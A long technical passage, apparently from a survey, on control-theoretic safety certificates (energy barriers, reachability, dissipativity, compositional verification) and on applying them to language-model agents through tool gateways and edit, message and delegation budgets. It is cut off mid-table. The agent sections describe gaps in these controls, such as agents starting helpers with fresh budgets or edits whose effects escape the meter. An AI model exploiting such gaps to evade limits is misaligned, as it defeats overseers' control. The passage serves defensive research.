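With a limit of one joule, a = 10 per second and a current energy of 0.8 joules, the arm may gain energy at no more than two watts. The filter needs the arm's inertia but no knowledge of the controller, and it can only remove energy. When the target position of a seven-joint Franka Panda arm jumped by 40 centimetres, its kinetic energy reached 2.3 joules without the filter but stayed within the one-joule limit with it. In another test, the arm pulled against a string that suddenly came loose. With a = 50, the arm briefly exceeded the limit, probably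 because its motors couldn't change torque fast enough.

The filter does not account for people pushing the arm unless it has an estimate of their force. If someone keeps adding power P, the kinetic energy settles at P/a above the limit. A steady five watts causes an excess of 0.1 joules when a = 50 and 1 joule when a = 5. A smaller a makes the filter brake earlier in normal use, but it also lets the same push raise the energy further above the limit.

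This barrier caps the energy the arm holds at any moment, whereas a tank caps the energy the arm uses over the whole run. With a one-joule barrier, the arm could hit a hundred objects with a joule each, because the motors can restore its speed after every collision. A one-joule tank without refills would stop the arm after about one such collision.

How large should T_max be? Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli (2026), in *Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, derive it from the force that human tissue can tolerate. If a robot of effective mass m_R hits a body part of effective mass m_H at speed v, and the body part is free to recoil, the energy that compresses the tissue is at most

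½ · m_R·m_H / (m_R + m_H) · v²

When a three-kilogram robot hits a one-kilogram body part that is free to move, the tissue absorbs a quarter of the robot's kinetic energy. Some published designs require all the kinetic energy to stay below what the tissue can absorb. That limit is correct for a hand trapped against a table but unnecessarily strict for one that can move away.

To limit the total, a designer can turn the dissipation inequality itself into a barrier. Notomista, Cai and colleagues (2019), in *Passivity-Based Decentralized Control of Multi-Robot Systems With Delays Using Control Barrier Functions*, define h as the energy that friction has removed so far minus the energy that the controller has injected. As long as h is not negative, the dissipation inequality holds. The barrier condition is

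power injected by the controller ≤ friction loss + a·h

One test used six wheeled robots that had to drive into formation. Each robot received the others' positions with delays of up to a third of a second. Without the filter, the distances between the robots never settled. With it, the robots reached the formation, and the filter made its largest changes to their commands at the start.

To make this an impact budget, the designer could start h at the size of the budget and leave out friction in the environment. A robot sanding a table loses most of its energy to friction, but that energy has still changed the table. The condition then becomes

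power injected ≤ a · (budget remaining)

With a budget of one joule and a = 2 per second, the robot may use up to two watts at first, but only one watt when half the budget is gone. Unlike an ordinary tank, the barrier version limits power as well as energy and avoids a sudden cut-off, but the robot can only use the last part of the budget slowly. In this example, it needs at least 1.15 seconds to use 90% of the budget.

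Zanella and colleagues describe an energy tank with barrier functions that can guarantee a maximum power and a minimum energy left in the tank, but can't enforce tight upper limits on energy and power at the same time. This makes the design hard to check against the technical specification for robots that work beside people.

### How large a system each method can handle

Grid-based Hamilton-Jacobi solvers are accurate but typically limited to fewer than six state variables, according to *Cooptimizing Safety and Performance Using Safety Value-Constrained Model Predictive Control* (2026). With 100 grid points per variable, six variables require 10¹² points.

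Neural networks can approximate the value function for much larger systems. The best-known method, DeepReach, trains a network to satisfy the Hamilton-Jacobi equation at randomly chosen states. *Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control* (2026) reports accurate results on benchmarks with up to 80 dimensions and uses its method to race a small car from observations made up of more than 16,000 numbers.

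An approximate Hamilton-Jacobi value function does not prove safety. *Reliable Conditioned Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability via Subsolution Learning on Exact Local Windows* (2026) tested learned safe sets for a simulated quadrotor with ten state variables. When the quadrotor started from states that DeepReach had classed as safe, it collided in 0.10% to 13.2% of runs, depending on the setting. The paper's own method reduced this to between 0.004% and 0.16%. That may be good enough for many robots, but the failure rate is measured rather than guaranteed, and it could be higher in other rooms.

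Verified neural barrier functions are mostly much smaller. *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation* (Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues, 2025) bounds a network's value and slope and splits regions much as α,β-CROWN does. On one benchmark this check took 1.7 seconds, while the solver dReal took more than ten minutes. The verified networks had up to 512 hidden neurons, but the benchmarks had only two to four state variables. The slowest check took 36 minutes and used three million regions on a desktop computer with an old graphics card. Storage functions have similar limits.

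In *Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems*, Kranzlmüller, Koller and colleagues (2026) train on whole sets of states instead of sample points. A training loss of zero then proves that the certificate is valid, so no separate verification step is needed. They report that the method scales well with the number of variables.

The largest certified systems are monotone, meaning that raising any state variable or input never lowers any variable at the next step. In *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity*, Alavi, Zamani and Jafarpour (2026) study such systems with software that divides the state space into boxes. If the highest corner of a box leads to a safe state, so does every other point in the box, because the other points lead to states that are no higher. The software can therefore check a few corners instead of doing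 a dense search.

Certifying a network of oscillators with 13,659 state variables took about 13 minutes and 13,666 simulator queries. In a separate test on population models, two rival methods succeeded with two variables but did not finish within 12 hours with three. The number of queries grows in proportion to the number of variables only if the number of boxes stays the same.

The forbidden states must also be those that are "too high", meaning that any state above a forbidden one is also forbidden. The neighbour's flat would qualify, since a warmer wall never makes the flat colder. Limiting impact in both directions would need two proofs, one that the flat never gets too warm and one, with all the signs reversed, that it never gets too cold. A robot arm or a pendulum is not monotone in its usual variables. Alavi and colleagues note that any system can be embedded in a larger monotone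 one, though the resulting bound may be looser.

### Choosing a method for an impact limit

Barrier functions are the best choice when the designer can specify the states to avoid, such as those where the robot's hand is near the switch for the sluice gate. The designer then needs only a model of the arm to keep the hand away.

Hamilton-Jacobi reachability is more suitable when harm becomes unavoidable some time before it happens, as with the trolley, and the system has only a few variables. It identifies exactly which states make harm unavoidable, so the policy keeps as much freedom as safety permits. With a larger system, the designer must accept a smaller safe set or a learned one without a proof.

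A Lyapunov function for the difference from the baseline proves that the policy's effects fade once it returns to the baseline action. In the neighbour's flat, the effects halve about every six and a half hours. The function doesn't limit how large the effects become before the policy returns to the baseline action. No such function exists for the displaced box, because the box stays where the policy left it.

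Supply rates suit harm that builds up from many small actions, such as heat, wear or repeated impacts, especially when no single state is clearly bad. They can also back up a barrier by limiting harm from hazards the designer didn't think of. The two can conflict, because an empty tank cuts off the motors even when they are needed to enforce the barrier. The designer can reserve part of the energy budget for the filter's corrections, which is enough if the filter acts only occasionally. But a barrier that requires energy continuously, like the pendulum's energy floor, will eventually exhaust any reserve.

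## Larger systems, many policies and language-model agents

Most of the certificates so far cover one policy and an environment with a few state variables. A power grid has thousands of variables, and many policies may act on it at once. Control engineers handle such systems by composition, certifying each part separately and then checking how the parts connect. This works well for networks of machines but is much harder to apply to a language-model agent, an AI system in which a language model acts by calling software tools.

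### Adding up the parts

Suppose that part i of a system has input u_i, output y_i, storage function S_i and supply rate s_i. Its input comes from the outputs of other parts and perhaps from an outside input d. The engineer wants a certificate for the whole system with supply rate s(d, e). Meissen, Lessard and colleagues (2014), in *Compositional Performance Certification of Interconnected Systems using ADMM*, prove a theorem that amounts to three steps:

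1. For each part, show that S_i grows by no more than s_i(u_i, y_i).
2. Find positive weights p_i for which Σ p_i s_i(u_i, y_i) ≤ s(d, e), whatever signals pass between the parts.
3. Multiply each part's inequality by its weight and add them all up. The total S = Σ p_i S_i then grows by no more than s(d, e), so it is a storage function for the whole system.

Step 2 involves only the signals between the parts, not their internal states. An engineer can therefore replace a part, or retrain its policy, without redoing the rest of the proof, as long as the new version satisfies the same inequality.

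Passive parts are the simplest case. Let u₁ = d − y₂ and u₂ = y₁, so that each part drives the other. With both weights equal to 1, the total supply is

u₁y₁ + u₂y₂ = (d − y₂)y₁ + y₁y₂ = d·y₁

The power one part sends through the connection equals the power the other receives, so the internal terms cancel and the whole system is passive from d to y₁, however strong the parts are. *Control-Oriented System Identification* notes that when d = 0, the sum of the two storage functions is a Lyapunov function.

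Meissen and colleagues tested this on networks of 50 lightly damped oscillators, joined by connections of random strength that neither add nor lose power. For each part, a solver takes a proposed supply rate and finds the closest one that the part can satisfy. A central solver then looks for a nearby set of supply rates that together certify the whole network, and proposes those for the next round. The algorithm certified all 100 random networks, even though the researchers did not specify that the oscillators were passive.

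Composition can also cover policies that the engineer knows only roughly. In another example, 20 vehicles drive in a line, and each adjusts its speed according to the distance to its neighbours. The certificate shows that the gain from a push on the last vehicle to the speed of the first is at most 0.71. This holds for any spacing rule that responds more strongly as the distance grows, provided that the response can take every value. A search for bad cases found a gain of 0.49, so the smallest true bound lies between 0.49 and 0.71. But the two vehicles on either side of a gap must respond to it equally and in opposite directions, like masses joined by a spring, and policies that two manufacturers trained separately would probably not do this.

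Summing separate storage functions can make a bound looser. For one pair of linear systems, the true gain is about 0.862, but no such sum can prove a gain below 1. Supply rates with memory, which depend on past and present signals, brought the provable bound down to 0.863.

### When two gains form a loop

Passive parts can't set off growing oscillations in one another. Parts with only a gain bound can. Suppose the first part has a gain of 0.5 and the second a gain of 1.5. The first receives the outside input plus the second's output, and the second receives the first's output. Write |y| for the size of a whole signal, measured as the square root of its sum of squares. If both parts start with no stored supply, then

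|y₁| ≤ 0.5(|d| + |y₂|) and |y₂| ≤ 1.5|y₁|

Substituting the second inequality into the first gives |y₁| ≤ 0.5|d| + 0.75|y₁|, and therefore

|y₁| ≤ 0.5/(1 − 0.75) · |d| = 2|d|

The three-step method gives the same answer with the weights 4 and 4/3:

4[0.25(d + y₂)² − y₁²] + (4/3)[2.25y₁² − y₂²] = 4d² − y₁² − 3(d − y₂/3)²

The last term is never positive, so the weighted supply is at most 4d² − y₁², which is the supply rate for a gain of 2.

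Suppose someone retrains the second policy and its gain rises from 1.5 to 1.9. The bound becomes 0.5/(1 − 0.95) = 10, so raising one gain by about a quarter makes the joint bound five times looser. At a gain of 2 the product reaches 1 and the method no longer gives a bound, although the system may still be harmless.

The first policy's own certificate gives a gain of 0.5 in all three cases, so a regulator who certified that policy alone would learn little about its effect when it runs alongside the other. If different firms run the two policies, someone has to set a maximum gain for each and recheck each policy against its limit after every update.

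### Separate budgets add up

Energy budgets have a similar problem. If each of N robots may use 6 joules, the budget in the earlier maze experiments, their certificates together allow 6N joules, or 600 joules for a hundred robots. The group is still passive, but it can break things.

How fast the permitted damage grows with the number of policies depends on what the designer wants to protect. One policy with a budget of two joules could stretch the trolley's spring by at most 20 centimetres. Four such policies could stretch it by at most 40 centimetres, because ½ × 100 × 0.4² = 8 joules, so the maximum displacement grows with the square root of the number of policies. Under a gain bound with a cap on the size of each action, it grows in proportion to the number of policies, since four policies that push in the same direction produce four times the action.

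The designer could divide one 6-joule energy budget equally among N robots, but 6/N joules may be too little for any of them to finish its task. A shared tank avoids this, but the robots must then communicate reliably. If two robots read the tank level at the same moment, both may try to draw the last joule.

### Learning certificates part by part

Jena, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Distributed Learning of Neural Lyapunov Functions for Large-Scale Networked Dissipative Systems*, combined composition with neural storage functions. They studied networks of microgrids, small local power grids with their own generators and loads. Their method repeats three steps:

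1. For each microgrid, train a neural storage function for the current supply rate and check it with the solver dReal.
2. Check whether the supply rates fit together for the network as a whole.
3. If they don't, adjust the supply rates and train again.

The largest test was a standard model of a distribution network, split into five microgrids with ten state variables in total. Training took 28 minutes, or 23 when the method also learned a local controller for each microgrid. A method that treated the network as one system never finished its verification, and it also failed on a network of four microgrids. It worked on a network of three, where it certified a larger region than the distributed method. The researchers used linear approximations of the equations for power flow between microgrids, so the proof for the network is exact only under those approximations.

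Lavaei and Angeli (2025), in *From Dissipativity Property to Data-Driven GAS Certificate of Degree-One Homogeneous Networks*, use recorded data instead of equations to look for a storage function that satisfies the dissipation inequality with a margin at every sample. If the gap between the inequality's two sides can only change by less than that margin between neighbouring samples, the inequality holds between them too. The method applies to systems in which scaling the state and input by any positive factor scales the next state by the same factor, so samples of one size are enough to cover all sizes. This excludes systems such as a heater with a maximum output.

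Their largest network is a ring of 10,000 parts with two state variables each. Finding a storage function took 1,296 samples and 2.14 seconds per part on a laptop, or about six hours for the whole network. The amount of data needed grows in proportion to the number of parts, but it would grow exponentially if the network were treated as a single system.

However, the printed certificate fails a simple check. If a part is at rest and the first state variable of its neighbour is 1, the part moves to 0.1 and its storage rises from zero to 0.016, but the printed supply rate allows a rise of only 0.0001. The samples may be the cause. Lavaei and Angeli report that every possible combination of state and input lies within 0.0155 of a sample, but covering four variables that closely would take more than a million samples. The network is still stable, because the size of each part's next state is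 at most 0.27 times its present size plus 0.1 times its neighbour's, and these factors add up to less than one.

Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Synthesis and Verification of String Stable Neural Certificates for Interconnected Systems*, use a condition of this kind for vehicle platoons, drone formations and microgrids, in which a small disturbance can grow as it passes from one part to the next. Each part has a neural function V_i, similar to a storage function, that must satisfy

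V_i(x_i⁺) ≤ Σ_j γ_ij V_j(x_j) + ψ|d_i|

The sum covers the part itself and its neighbours, and each part's gains γ_ij must add up to at most 1 − ε. At every step, the largest V_i in the network therefore loses at least a fraction ε of its value and gains at most ψ times the largest disturbance. In the long run, the largest V_i is at most ψ/ε times that disturbance, however many parts the network has. With ψ = 1 and ε = 0.1, this factor is 10.

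A verifier such as α,β-CROWN can check this condition one part at a time, and parts with the same structure can share a certificate. Used as an impact limit on a power grid, the bound would limit the change to the worst-affected household, but the total change across all households could still grow with their number.

Delays make the task harder, because the verifier must consider each part's recent history as well as its present state. Zhou, Wang and Yang (2026), in *Neural Vector Lyapunov-Razumikhin Certificates for Delayed Interconnected Systems*, describe direct verification over the whole state space as intractable. They check only the histories the system can reach from a stated set of starting conditions, until its state is close enough to rest for a simpler check. Their guarantee weakens as delays grow. With one constant in their theorem set to 2, effects fade by no more than 16%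 per step when delays last up to three steps, and by no more than 7% when they last up to nine.

### How the cost grows

Composition saves so much work because most searches take exponentially longer as the number of variables grows. The 21-hour search for the pole on a cart covered only four variables. With 100 grid points per variable, a direct search over the ten state variables of the five microgrids would involve 10²⁰ points. Searching each microgrid separately covers four variables at a time, two states and two inputs, because a storage function has to satisfy its inequality for states and inputs together, as Wang and colleagues point out. The five separate searches involve only 5 × 10⁸ points in total.

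Composition also helps algebraic methods. When Meissen and colleagues searched directly for a storage function for a whole network, the calculation became unmanageable above 16 parts with polynomial equations, or above 6 parts whose equations were ratios of polynomials. With composition, they certified networks of 200 parts of the second kind.

These savings depend on each part having few neighbours. In another of Lavaei and Angeli's experiments, 20 rooms exchange heat, and the method has no information about which rooms adjoin. It treats the temperatures of the other 19 rooms as inputs to each room, so every search covers 20 variables, as many as the whole network has. This approach is not enough if the connections also change over time. *Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems* (2026), a survey, lists networks with unknown and changing connections as a problem for future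 research. Language-model agents form such networks whenever they can choose whom to contact.

### State, port and supply for a language-model agent

The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes tools as the main link between a model's reasoning and its actions in the outside world. A tool may be as simple as a calculator or as open-ended as a desktop computer. The tool interface is the obvious candidate for a port, because software can record every call through it and block some of them.

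The state is harder to define. It includes the files, databases and mailboxes that the tools can reach, and the people and programs that react to what the agent does there. A joint proof for agent and environment would also have to cover the agent's memory, the text it is working on and the behaviour of the language model. The model has billions of parameters, whereas the verified networks described earlier had at most a few hundred neurons.

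The supply is the hardest of the three because no law comparable to energy conservation links a tool call to its consequences. At a mechanical port, energy conservation links the energy that leaves the robot to the change in the object it touches.

### What the control-theoretic papers prove

Perrier makes the best general case for applying control theory to language models anyway. Much alignment research tests particular models under particular conditions, which makes the results hard to compare or generalise. Control theory offers a common mathematical language and guarantees that hold across a stated range of conditions. Perrier answers the objection that language models are too large and complicated for control theory by arguing that robust and stochastic control were designed for uncertain systems, and that even approximate models can provide safety bounds. This is fair, but an approximate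 model gives a bound only if we know how large its error can be.

Perrier's worked example is much simpler than a real agent. It treats training as a process in which each update moves the model's weights and random noise disturbs them. It reduces the model's behaviour to a single score, a fixed linear function of the weights plus more noise, although a real language model's behaviour is not a linear function of its weights. Under these assumptions, standard theory gives the best controller. The example does not calculate any of the input-output gains that the paper recommends.

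Eslami and Yu (2026), in *A Control-Theoretic Foundation for Agentic Systems*, prove more. They consider an AI agent inside a control loop that may adjust the controller, switch to another one, call tools, rearrange its own software and revise its goals. Each of these can be harmless alone and destabilising in combination. Their main theorem guarantees stability if

decay rate > a + g + βτ + (ln ν)/T + (ln ν′)/T′

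The decay rate is how fast a Lyapunov function would fall if the agent changed nothing. The terms a and g account for changes to parameters and goals, and βτ accounts for the total delay τ. The agent switches controllers every T seconds on average, and each switch multiplies the Lyapunov function by at most ν. The last term accounts for changes to the software's structure in the same way. Eslami and Yu describe the inequality as a stability budget that all these activities share.

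Suppose the decay rate is 1 per second, parameter changes reduce it by 0.2 and delay reduces it by another 0.3, leaving 0.5. If each switch can double the Lyapunov function and nothing else changes, switches must be more than 0.69/0.5 ≈ 1.4 seconds apart on average. If slower tool calls double the delay, the minimum rises to about 3.5 seconds. In a simulation of two controllers, each stable by itself, with no delay or adaptation, the theoretical minimum was 1.30 seconds between switches. This was only slightly conservative, since the simulated system became unstable below about 1.2 seconds.

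Under the theorem's assumptions, the agent's memory, parameters and goals all settle down along with the machine it controls. An agent that keeps accumulating memories or taking on new goals does not satisfy those assumptions. Eslami and Yu acknowledge that the constants may be hard to bound for language models and that the theorem covers only one agent. If several agents share the budget, none of them can check the inequality alone. The theorem also establishes only stability, so it does not limit how much the machine changes before settling.

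Du and Chan (2026), in *Large Language Models in the Loop*, survey a more cautious design, in which a language model occasionally adjusts the targets or limits of a fast controller that engineers have already certified. In this design, slow responses count as delays, failed calls as lost messages and false outputs as bounded disturbances. Du and Chan argue that the system stays close to stable if the model's errors are bounded and the fast controller tolerates them, but they call this a "design template, not a theorem". They regard the lack of formal stability proofs as the field's central open problem.

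This design can limit impact without requiring an estimate of how often the language model is wrong. Suppose the model chooses the temperature of the wall next to the neighbour's flat, and the software accepts only values within two degrees of the baseline. The flat's temperature then never differs from its own baseline by more than two degrees, whatever the model writes. The proof relies on knowing the equation for the flat, and it covers only what the agent does through the wall.

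Other work applies control theory to the language model itself. *When control meets large language models* (Nosrati, Tepljakov and colleagues, 2026) reviews ways to steer a model's output through its prompts, parameters and internal activity. However, limiting a model's output, like bounding a controller's gain, does not limit the effects of that output.

In *The CASE Framework*, Telukunta, Lilis and Baron (2026) doubt that control theory is enough for groups of agents, arguing that guarantees for single agents don't add up to guarantees for the group. Of the documented failures they reviewed, 82% involved more than one of four levels: single agents, groups of agents, teams of people and agents, and whole fleets. Guarantees based on dissipativity can combine, but only when the engineer knows each part's supply rate and how the parts connect. For language-model agents, engineers usually know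 neither, so the objection holds in practice. The paper proposes giving a fleet an allowance for poor decisions and reducing its autonomy as the allowance runs out. This resembles an energy tank, but the software subtracts a mistake only after someone has noticed it.

### Counting money, records and permissions

A designer could meter something simpler than energy. Suppose every tool call passes through a gateway that assigns it a cost, subtracts the cost from a budget and blocks any call that the budget can't cover. The total cost can then never exceed the starting budget, whichever language model makes the calls. The difficulty is to choose a cost that says something about impact:

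| Supply | What the gateway can enforce | What the count leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Money spent | Total payments from an account | Contracts that cost nothing to sign, and what the money buys |
| Records changed | Number of direct edits | Programs and people that act on an edited record |
| Permissions used | Which tools and files the agent can touch | How often the agent uses each one, and to what effect |
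| Messages sent | Number of messages | What the recipients do |

Records come closest to having a proper certificate. Let S be the number of records that differ from a baseline copy of the database. An edit to n records raises S by at most n, so S is a storage function whose supply is the number of records edited, much as the box's displacement was a storage function for the total push. This holds as long as nothing else responds to the edits.

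In a real company, other programs and people usually change records too. If the agent changes the tax rate in one record, an accounting program may recalculate 50,000 invoices. S then rises by 50,001, but the gateway counts only one edit. The next day an employee may copy the wrong rate into another system, which raises the number of wrong records without any supply from the agent. The designer could count the first edit as 50,001, but only by knowing what the accounting program will do. As with the robot at the sluice gate, the meter is accurate but doesn't measure the source of most of the effect.

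A storage function for the environment's response is therefore still missing. Without it, a budget of 100 edits limits the agent's activity but not its impact. Such a limit can still be useful because it stops an agent from overwriting a million records one by one and gives people time to notice a mistake.

Counts also combine well if delegation doesn't create new budget. An agent that can start helpers with fresh budgets has no overall limit. The gateway can prevent this by deducting each helper's budget from its parent's, so an agent with 100 edits that gives a helper 30 keeps 70. The transfer cancels in the total, as power does between passive parts. The first agent and all its helpers can therefore make at most 100 edits in total, however many helpers there are.

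A similar rule could limit chains of messages. Suppose the gateway lets each agent send other agents at most 0.9 messages, on average, for every message it has received. If D messages arrive from outside and the agents receive R in total, then R ≤ D + 0.9R, so R is at most 10D. This small-gain bound holds for any number of agents. The rule would stop an agent from passing one request on to 20 others, so tasks that require this would need a separate allowance. It also counts all messages equally, although a single one might persuade an employee to transfer the company's savings.

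## How learning and model error void the certificate

A dissipativity certificate is a proof about particular equations. If training changes the policy, or the real environment differs from the model, the proof may no longer apply, even though the controller keeps running.

### Weights that change

The room's certificate, with γ = 0.5, is for the thermostat u = −0.1x. Suppose the thermostat keeps learning after installation and an update changes the gain from 0.1 to 0.05. The closed loop becomes x_{k+1} = 0.85 x_k + 0.1 d_k and the smallest possible γ rises to 0.67, so the old bound no longer holds.

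Verifying the policy again after every update is too slow if the policy learns every hour and a search takes 21 hours, as it did for the cart with the pole. But a verifier can reuse some of its earlier work. If it splits the set of states into boxes, it ends with a record of the splits it needed, and *Incremental Verification of Neural Networks* (2023) starts the new proof from a modified version of that record instead of from one large box. *Online Verification of Deep Neural Networks under Domain Shift or Network Updates* (2021) avoids some repeat checks by replacing each weight with an interval and verifying the resulting network once. The result holds as long as the weights stay inside their intervals. Wider intervals allow larger updates but give looser bounds, so the proof may fail.

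Designers can also restrict updates to an already certified region of weights. For thermostats of the form u = −kx, the storage function S = 5x² certifies γ = 0.5 for every k from 0.1 to 1.7. Training can change k freely in that range, and the software only has to move a value such as 0.05 back to 0.1. *Provably Safe Model Updates* (Elmecker-Plakolm and Fasterling, 2025) looks for the largest such region around a trained network, and its guarantee holds whatever data or algorithm produced the update. In tests, the method prevented networks from losing earlier skills at least as well as uncertified methods did. *SafeAdapt* (2026) applies the idea to reinforcement learning, clipping each weight back into the region after every update. The region guarantees safety only in the task it was computed for, so a policy that moves to a different environment needs a new proof.

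In the thermostat example, a single storage function covers the whole range of k, which matters if the weights change while the system is running. If each version of the policy has its own storage function, the stored amount can jump at an update. Replacing 5x² with 10x² when the room is three degrees too cold adds 45 units without any matching supply, and frequent updates could keep adding such amounts.

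*Learning Dissipative Neural Dynamical Systems* (2023) points out that changing a network's biases, the constants added inside each layer, doesn't void an incremental certificate, because the biases cancel when one trajectory is subtracted from another. But they don't cancel when the policy is compared with a baseline that doesn't use it. A thermostat with the law u = −0.1x + 0.5, for example, responds to the weather exactly as before but keeps the room 2.5 degrees warmer than the original thermostat would.

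A wrapper that doesn't depend on the policy's weights, such as an energy tank or a cap on action size, needs no new proof after an update. The drawback is that its limit makes no use of what the policy has learned.

### Low training loss

A low training loss for a storage function provides only what Jena and colleagues call an empirical guarantee, and even a very large sample can miss a violation. Suppose a system has ten variables and the dissipation inequality fails only when each of them lies in a particular fifth of its range. The violating region is then about one ten-millionth of the whole range, so a million random samples would miss it entirely about 90% of the time.

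A low average loss can also hide violations that do appear in the samples. Suppose a learner proposes S = 5x² and γ = 0.49 for the room with its original thermostat. The inequality fails for only about a tenth of the combinations of indoor and outdoor temperature, those near x = 0.5d, but the room settles at x = 0.5d in any steady weather. In a ten-degree frost, the storage exceeds what the inequality allows by about one unit every hour the frost lasts.

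A sound verifier solves both problems, although it may reject safe regions too, as it perhaps did in the 2026 pendulum experiment.

### A wrong model

A verified inequality still depends on the environment model. Engineers usually allow for some error by proving the inequality for a set of models, known as an uncertainty set. In the neighbour's flat, the temperature difference follows Δ_{k+1} = aΔ_k + 0.1v_k, and a was 0.9. Suppose the engineer knows only that a is between 0.88 and 0.92. The storage function S = 12.5Δ² then certifies γ = 1.25 for every value in that range, even if a changes from hour to hour. This γ is 0.25 higher than when a is known to be exactly 0.9.

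If the neighbour adds insulation and a rises to 0.95, the smallest true γ is 2. At 0.99 it is 10, and at 1 no finite γ exists. The theorem is still correct, but it no longer applies to this flat. A wider uncertainty set would have covered the rise to 0.95 but given a looser bound.

Software could check for such changes by comparing each measurement with the model's prediction. But the predictions for a = 0.92 and a = 0.95 differ by only 0.03 degrees an hour when the flat is one degree from its baseline. With a thermometer accurate to 0.1 degrees, the software couldn't reliably detect the error until the flat was more than three degrees from its baseline. By then the policy might already have exceeded its limit.

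An uncertainty set also covers only the kinds of error that the engineer described. A range for a does not include a new door between the flats or a second heater that reacts to the first. Lv, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Ensuring Deployment-Time Safety of Neural Network Controlled Systems via Localized Certificate Repair*, study a change of this sort for barrier certificates, in which a new obstacle appears after the controller is already in use. Their software works as follows:

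1. It draws a box around the obstacle and keeps the old policy and certificate everywhere else.
2. Inside the box, it tries to repair the certificate alone. If that fails, it adjusts the policy as well, and as a last resort it retrains both for the box.
3. It checks that the old and new certificates fit together wherever the system could enter or leave the box.

The repair worked for all five new obstacles on four benchmarks and took tens of seconds on average. Training a new controller and certificate from scratch failed in most cases, and where it succeeded, the repair was 17.3 times faster. The repaired controllers earned 16.2% less reward than the original policy. The method requires that the robot's sensors find the obstacle and that the equations of motion remain correct. A similar repair for a dissipativity certificate would have to prevent the storage function from jumping at the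 edge of the box.

### Networks that are dissipative by construction

When no one has equations for the environment, a neural network can learn them from recordings. Some networks are dissipative whatever their weights, which may seem to remove the need for a separate proof. Okamoto and Kojima (2025), in *Learning Deep Dissipative Dynamics*, build such networks by correcting the output of an ordinary one. In the simplest case, with a supply rate of zero, the network proposes a rate of change f(x), and the software replaces it with

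f(x) − ∇V(x) · max(0, ∇V(x)·f(x)) / |∇V(x)|²

Here V is a learned storage function, and ∇V points in the direction in which V rises fastest. If f would make V rise, the formula removes the part of f that does so. Other supply rates need a longer formula of the same type. The network and the correction are trained together, so the final model fits the data as well as the constraint allows.

The correction makes the learned model stable even when the real system is unstable. Suppose x is the size of a patch of mould that grows by 20% a day. An ordinary network would learn f(x) = 0.2x. With V = x², the correction changes this to f(x) = 0, so the patch never grows in the model, and a proof based on the model would wrongly guarantee that the real patch stays small.

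Okamoto and Kojima avoid this problem by assuming that the real system is known to be dissipative. Their aim is better prediction, particularly for inputs unlike the training data. They tested the method on three simulated systems:

- The first was a mass on a damped spring. With 100 training signals, the dissipative model's average error was 0.212, compared with 0.250 for an ordinary network. With 1,000 signals the ordinary network did better, with an error of 0.029 compared with 0.060. The results varied widely between runs.
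- The robot-arm experiment used a chain of linked pendulums, a standard simplified model of an arm. The training inputs lasted 100 steps. When the test inputs lasted longer, the ordinary network's predictions diverged after about 200 steps, and so did those of a model that was only guaranteed to be stable without input. The dissipative model's predictions stayed bounded.
- In the fluid experiment, the models predicted the flow behind a cylinder from the flow in front of it, each described by 16 velocities. Both kinds of network were about equally accurate on inputs like those in training. On longer inputs of a different shape, the dissipative model was more accurate, although its error also began to grow after eight seconds, the length of the training signals.

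These experiments show that a correct assumption about the environment improves a model's predictions outside its training data. They don't test whether the assumption is correct, and the designer must choose the supply rate from prior knowledge.

Luong and Moon compared their own dissipative networks with this method. On the mass and spring, their networks trained in about eight minutes, while this method took more than six hours and had over three times the error. They also tested their networks against ordinary ones on three systems, with and without noise. The dissipative networks were more accurate in all six cases with 100 training samples, but in only one with 200. The constraint is most useful when data are scarce, which is also when it is hardest to check that the environment satisfies it.

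To prove something about the environment, we need a bound on the model's error. Suppose the model of the neighbour's flat has a = 0.9, S = 10Δ² and γ = 1. If the wall and the flat are both one degree too warm, the supply is zero and the model predicts no change. But if the real flat ends up 1.01 degrees too warm, the storage rises by about 0.2 and the dissipation inequality fails. The model must therefore satisfy the inequality with a margin at least as large as any extra storage the model's error could cause.

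Xu, Sivaranjani and Gupta (2025) try to calculate this margin in *Learning Neural Koopman Operators with Dissipativity Guarantees*. A neural network converts the state into a longer list of numbers that changes approximately linearly. They train this model without constraints, then change its matrices as little as possible to make it dissipative with a margin. The margin must exceed the combined effect of measurement noise, errors at 250,000 test points and possible variation in the error between those points. Near the resting point the margin vanishes but the errors don't, so the guarantee excludes a region around that point.

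In a simulation of an oscillator, the first model predicted the movement accurately but wasn't dissipative. Changes of at most 0.003 to its matrices made it dissipative. Accuracy therefore doesn't guarantee dissipativity, and a tiny difference in the weights can determine whether a model has a certificate.

The claimed guarantee for the real oscillator is doubtful. Xu and colleagues assume that the oscillator is dissipative for their chosen supply rate, but when it is at rest with no input, its printed output is 0.8, which makes the supply rate −0.0064. Dissipativity would then require the storage to fall at every step while the state stayed the same, which is impossible. The printed proof also has no term for the error in the model's predicted next state, even though that error affects the growth in storage.

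### Certificates from recorded data

An engineer can look for a storage function that works for every model consistent with the data, instead of choosing one model and bounding its error. Koch, Berberich and Allgöwer (2020), in *Provably robust verification of dissipativity properties from data*, do this for linear systems from a single recorded trajectory. They assume the next state is Ax + Bu plus bounded noise, with A and B unknown. The recording and the noise bound rule out some values of A and B, and a matrix inequality then tests whether one storage function works for all the remaining values.

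The neighbour's flat shows the effect of noise. Suppose the wall is at its baseline temperature and the flat's deviation falls from 2 degrees to 1.8 in an hour. If noise can account for up to 0.1 degrees, a is between 0.85 and 0.95, and the engineer can certify γ = 2 but nothing smaller. If noise can account for 0.2 degrees, a could be 1, and the engineer can't certify any bound. Starting from a larger deviation would tighten the bound. If the deviation fell from 20 degrees to 18 with noise of up to 0.1 degrees, the engineer could certify γ = 1.05. But someone would first have to make the neighbour's flat 20 degrees too warm, which is the kind of change the limit is meant to prevent.

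The inputs must also vary enough to separate the effect of the action from the effect of the state. A log of the room's thermostat does not meet this condition, because u always equals −0.1x. In normal weather the log shows the deviation shrinking to 0.8 of its value each hour. This fits both a room that keeps 0.9 of its deviation with a heater of the expected strength and a room that keeps 0.8 with a heater that does nothing. A deterministic policy's own logs may therefore be of little use for certifying its impact, however long they are. Randomly varying the actions would fix this but would add disturbance.

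Koch and colleagues tested the method on a real pair of water tanks. They varied the voltage of a pump for 18 seconds and measured the water levels every 0.4 seconds. The resulting bound on the gain from voltage to water level depended on how much noise they assumed:

| Method | Gain |
|---|---|
| Physical equations with fitted constants | 6.85, no guarantee |
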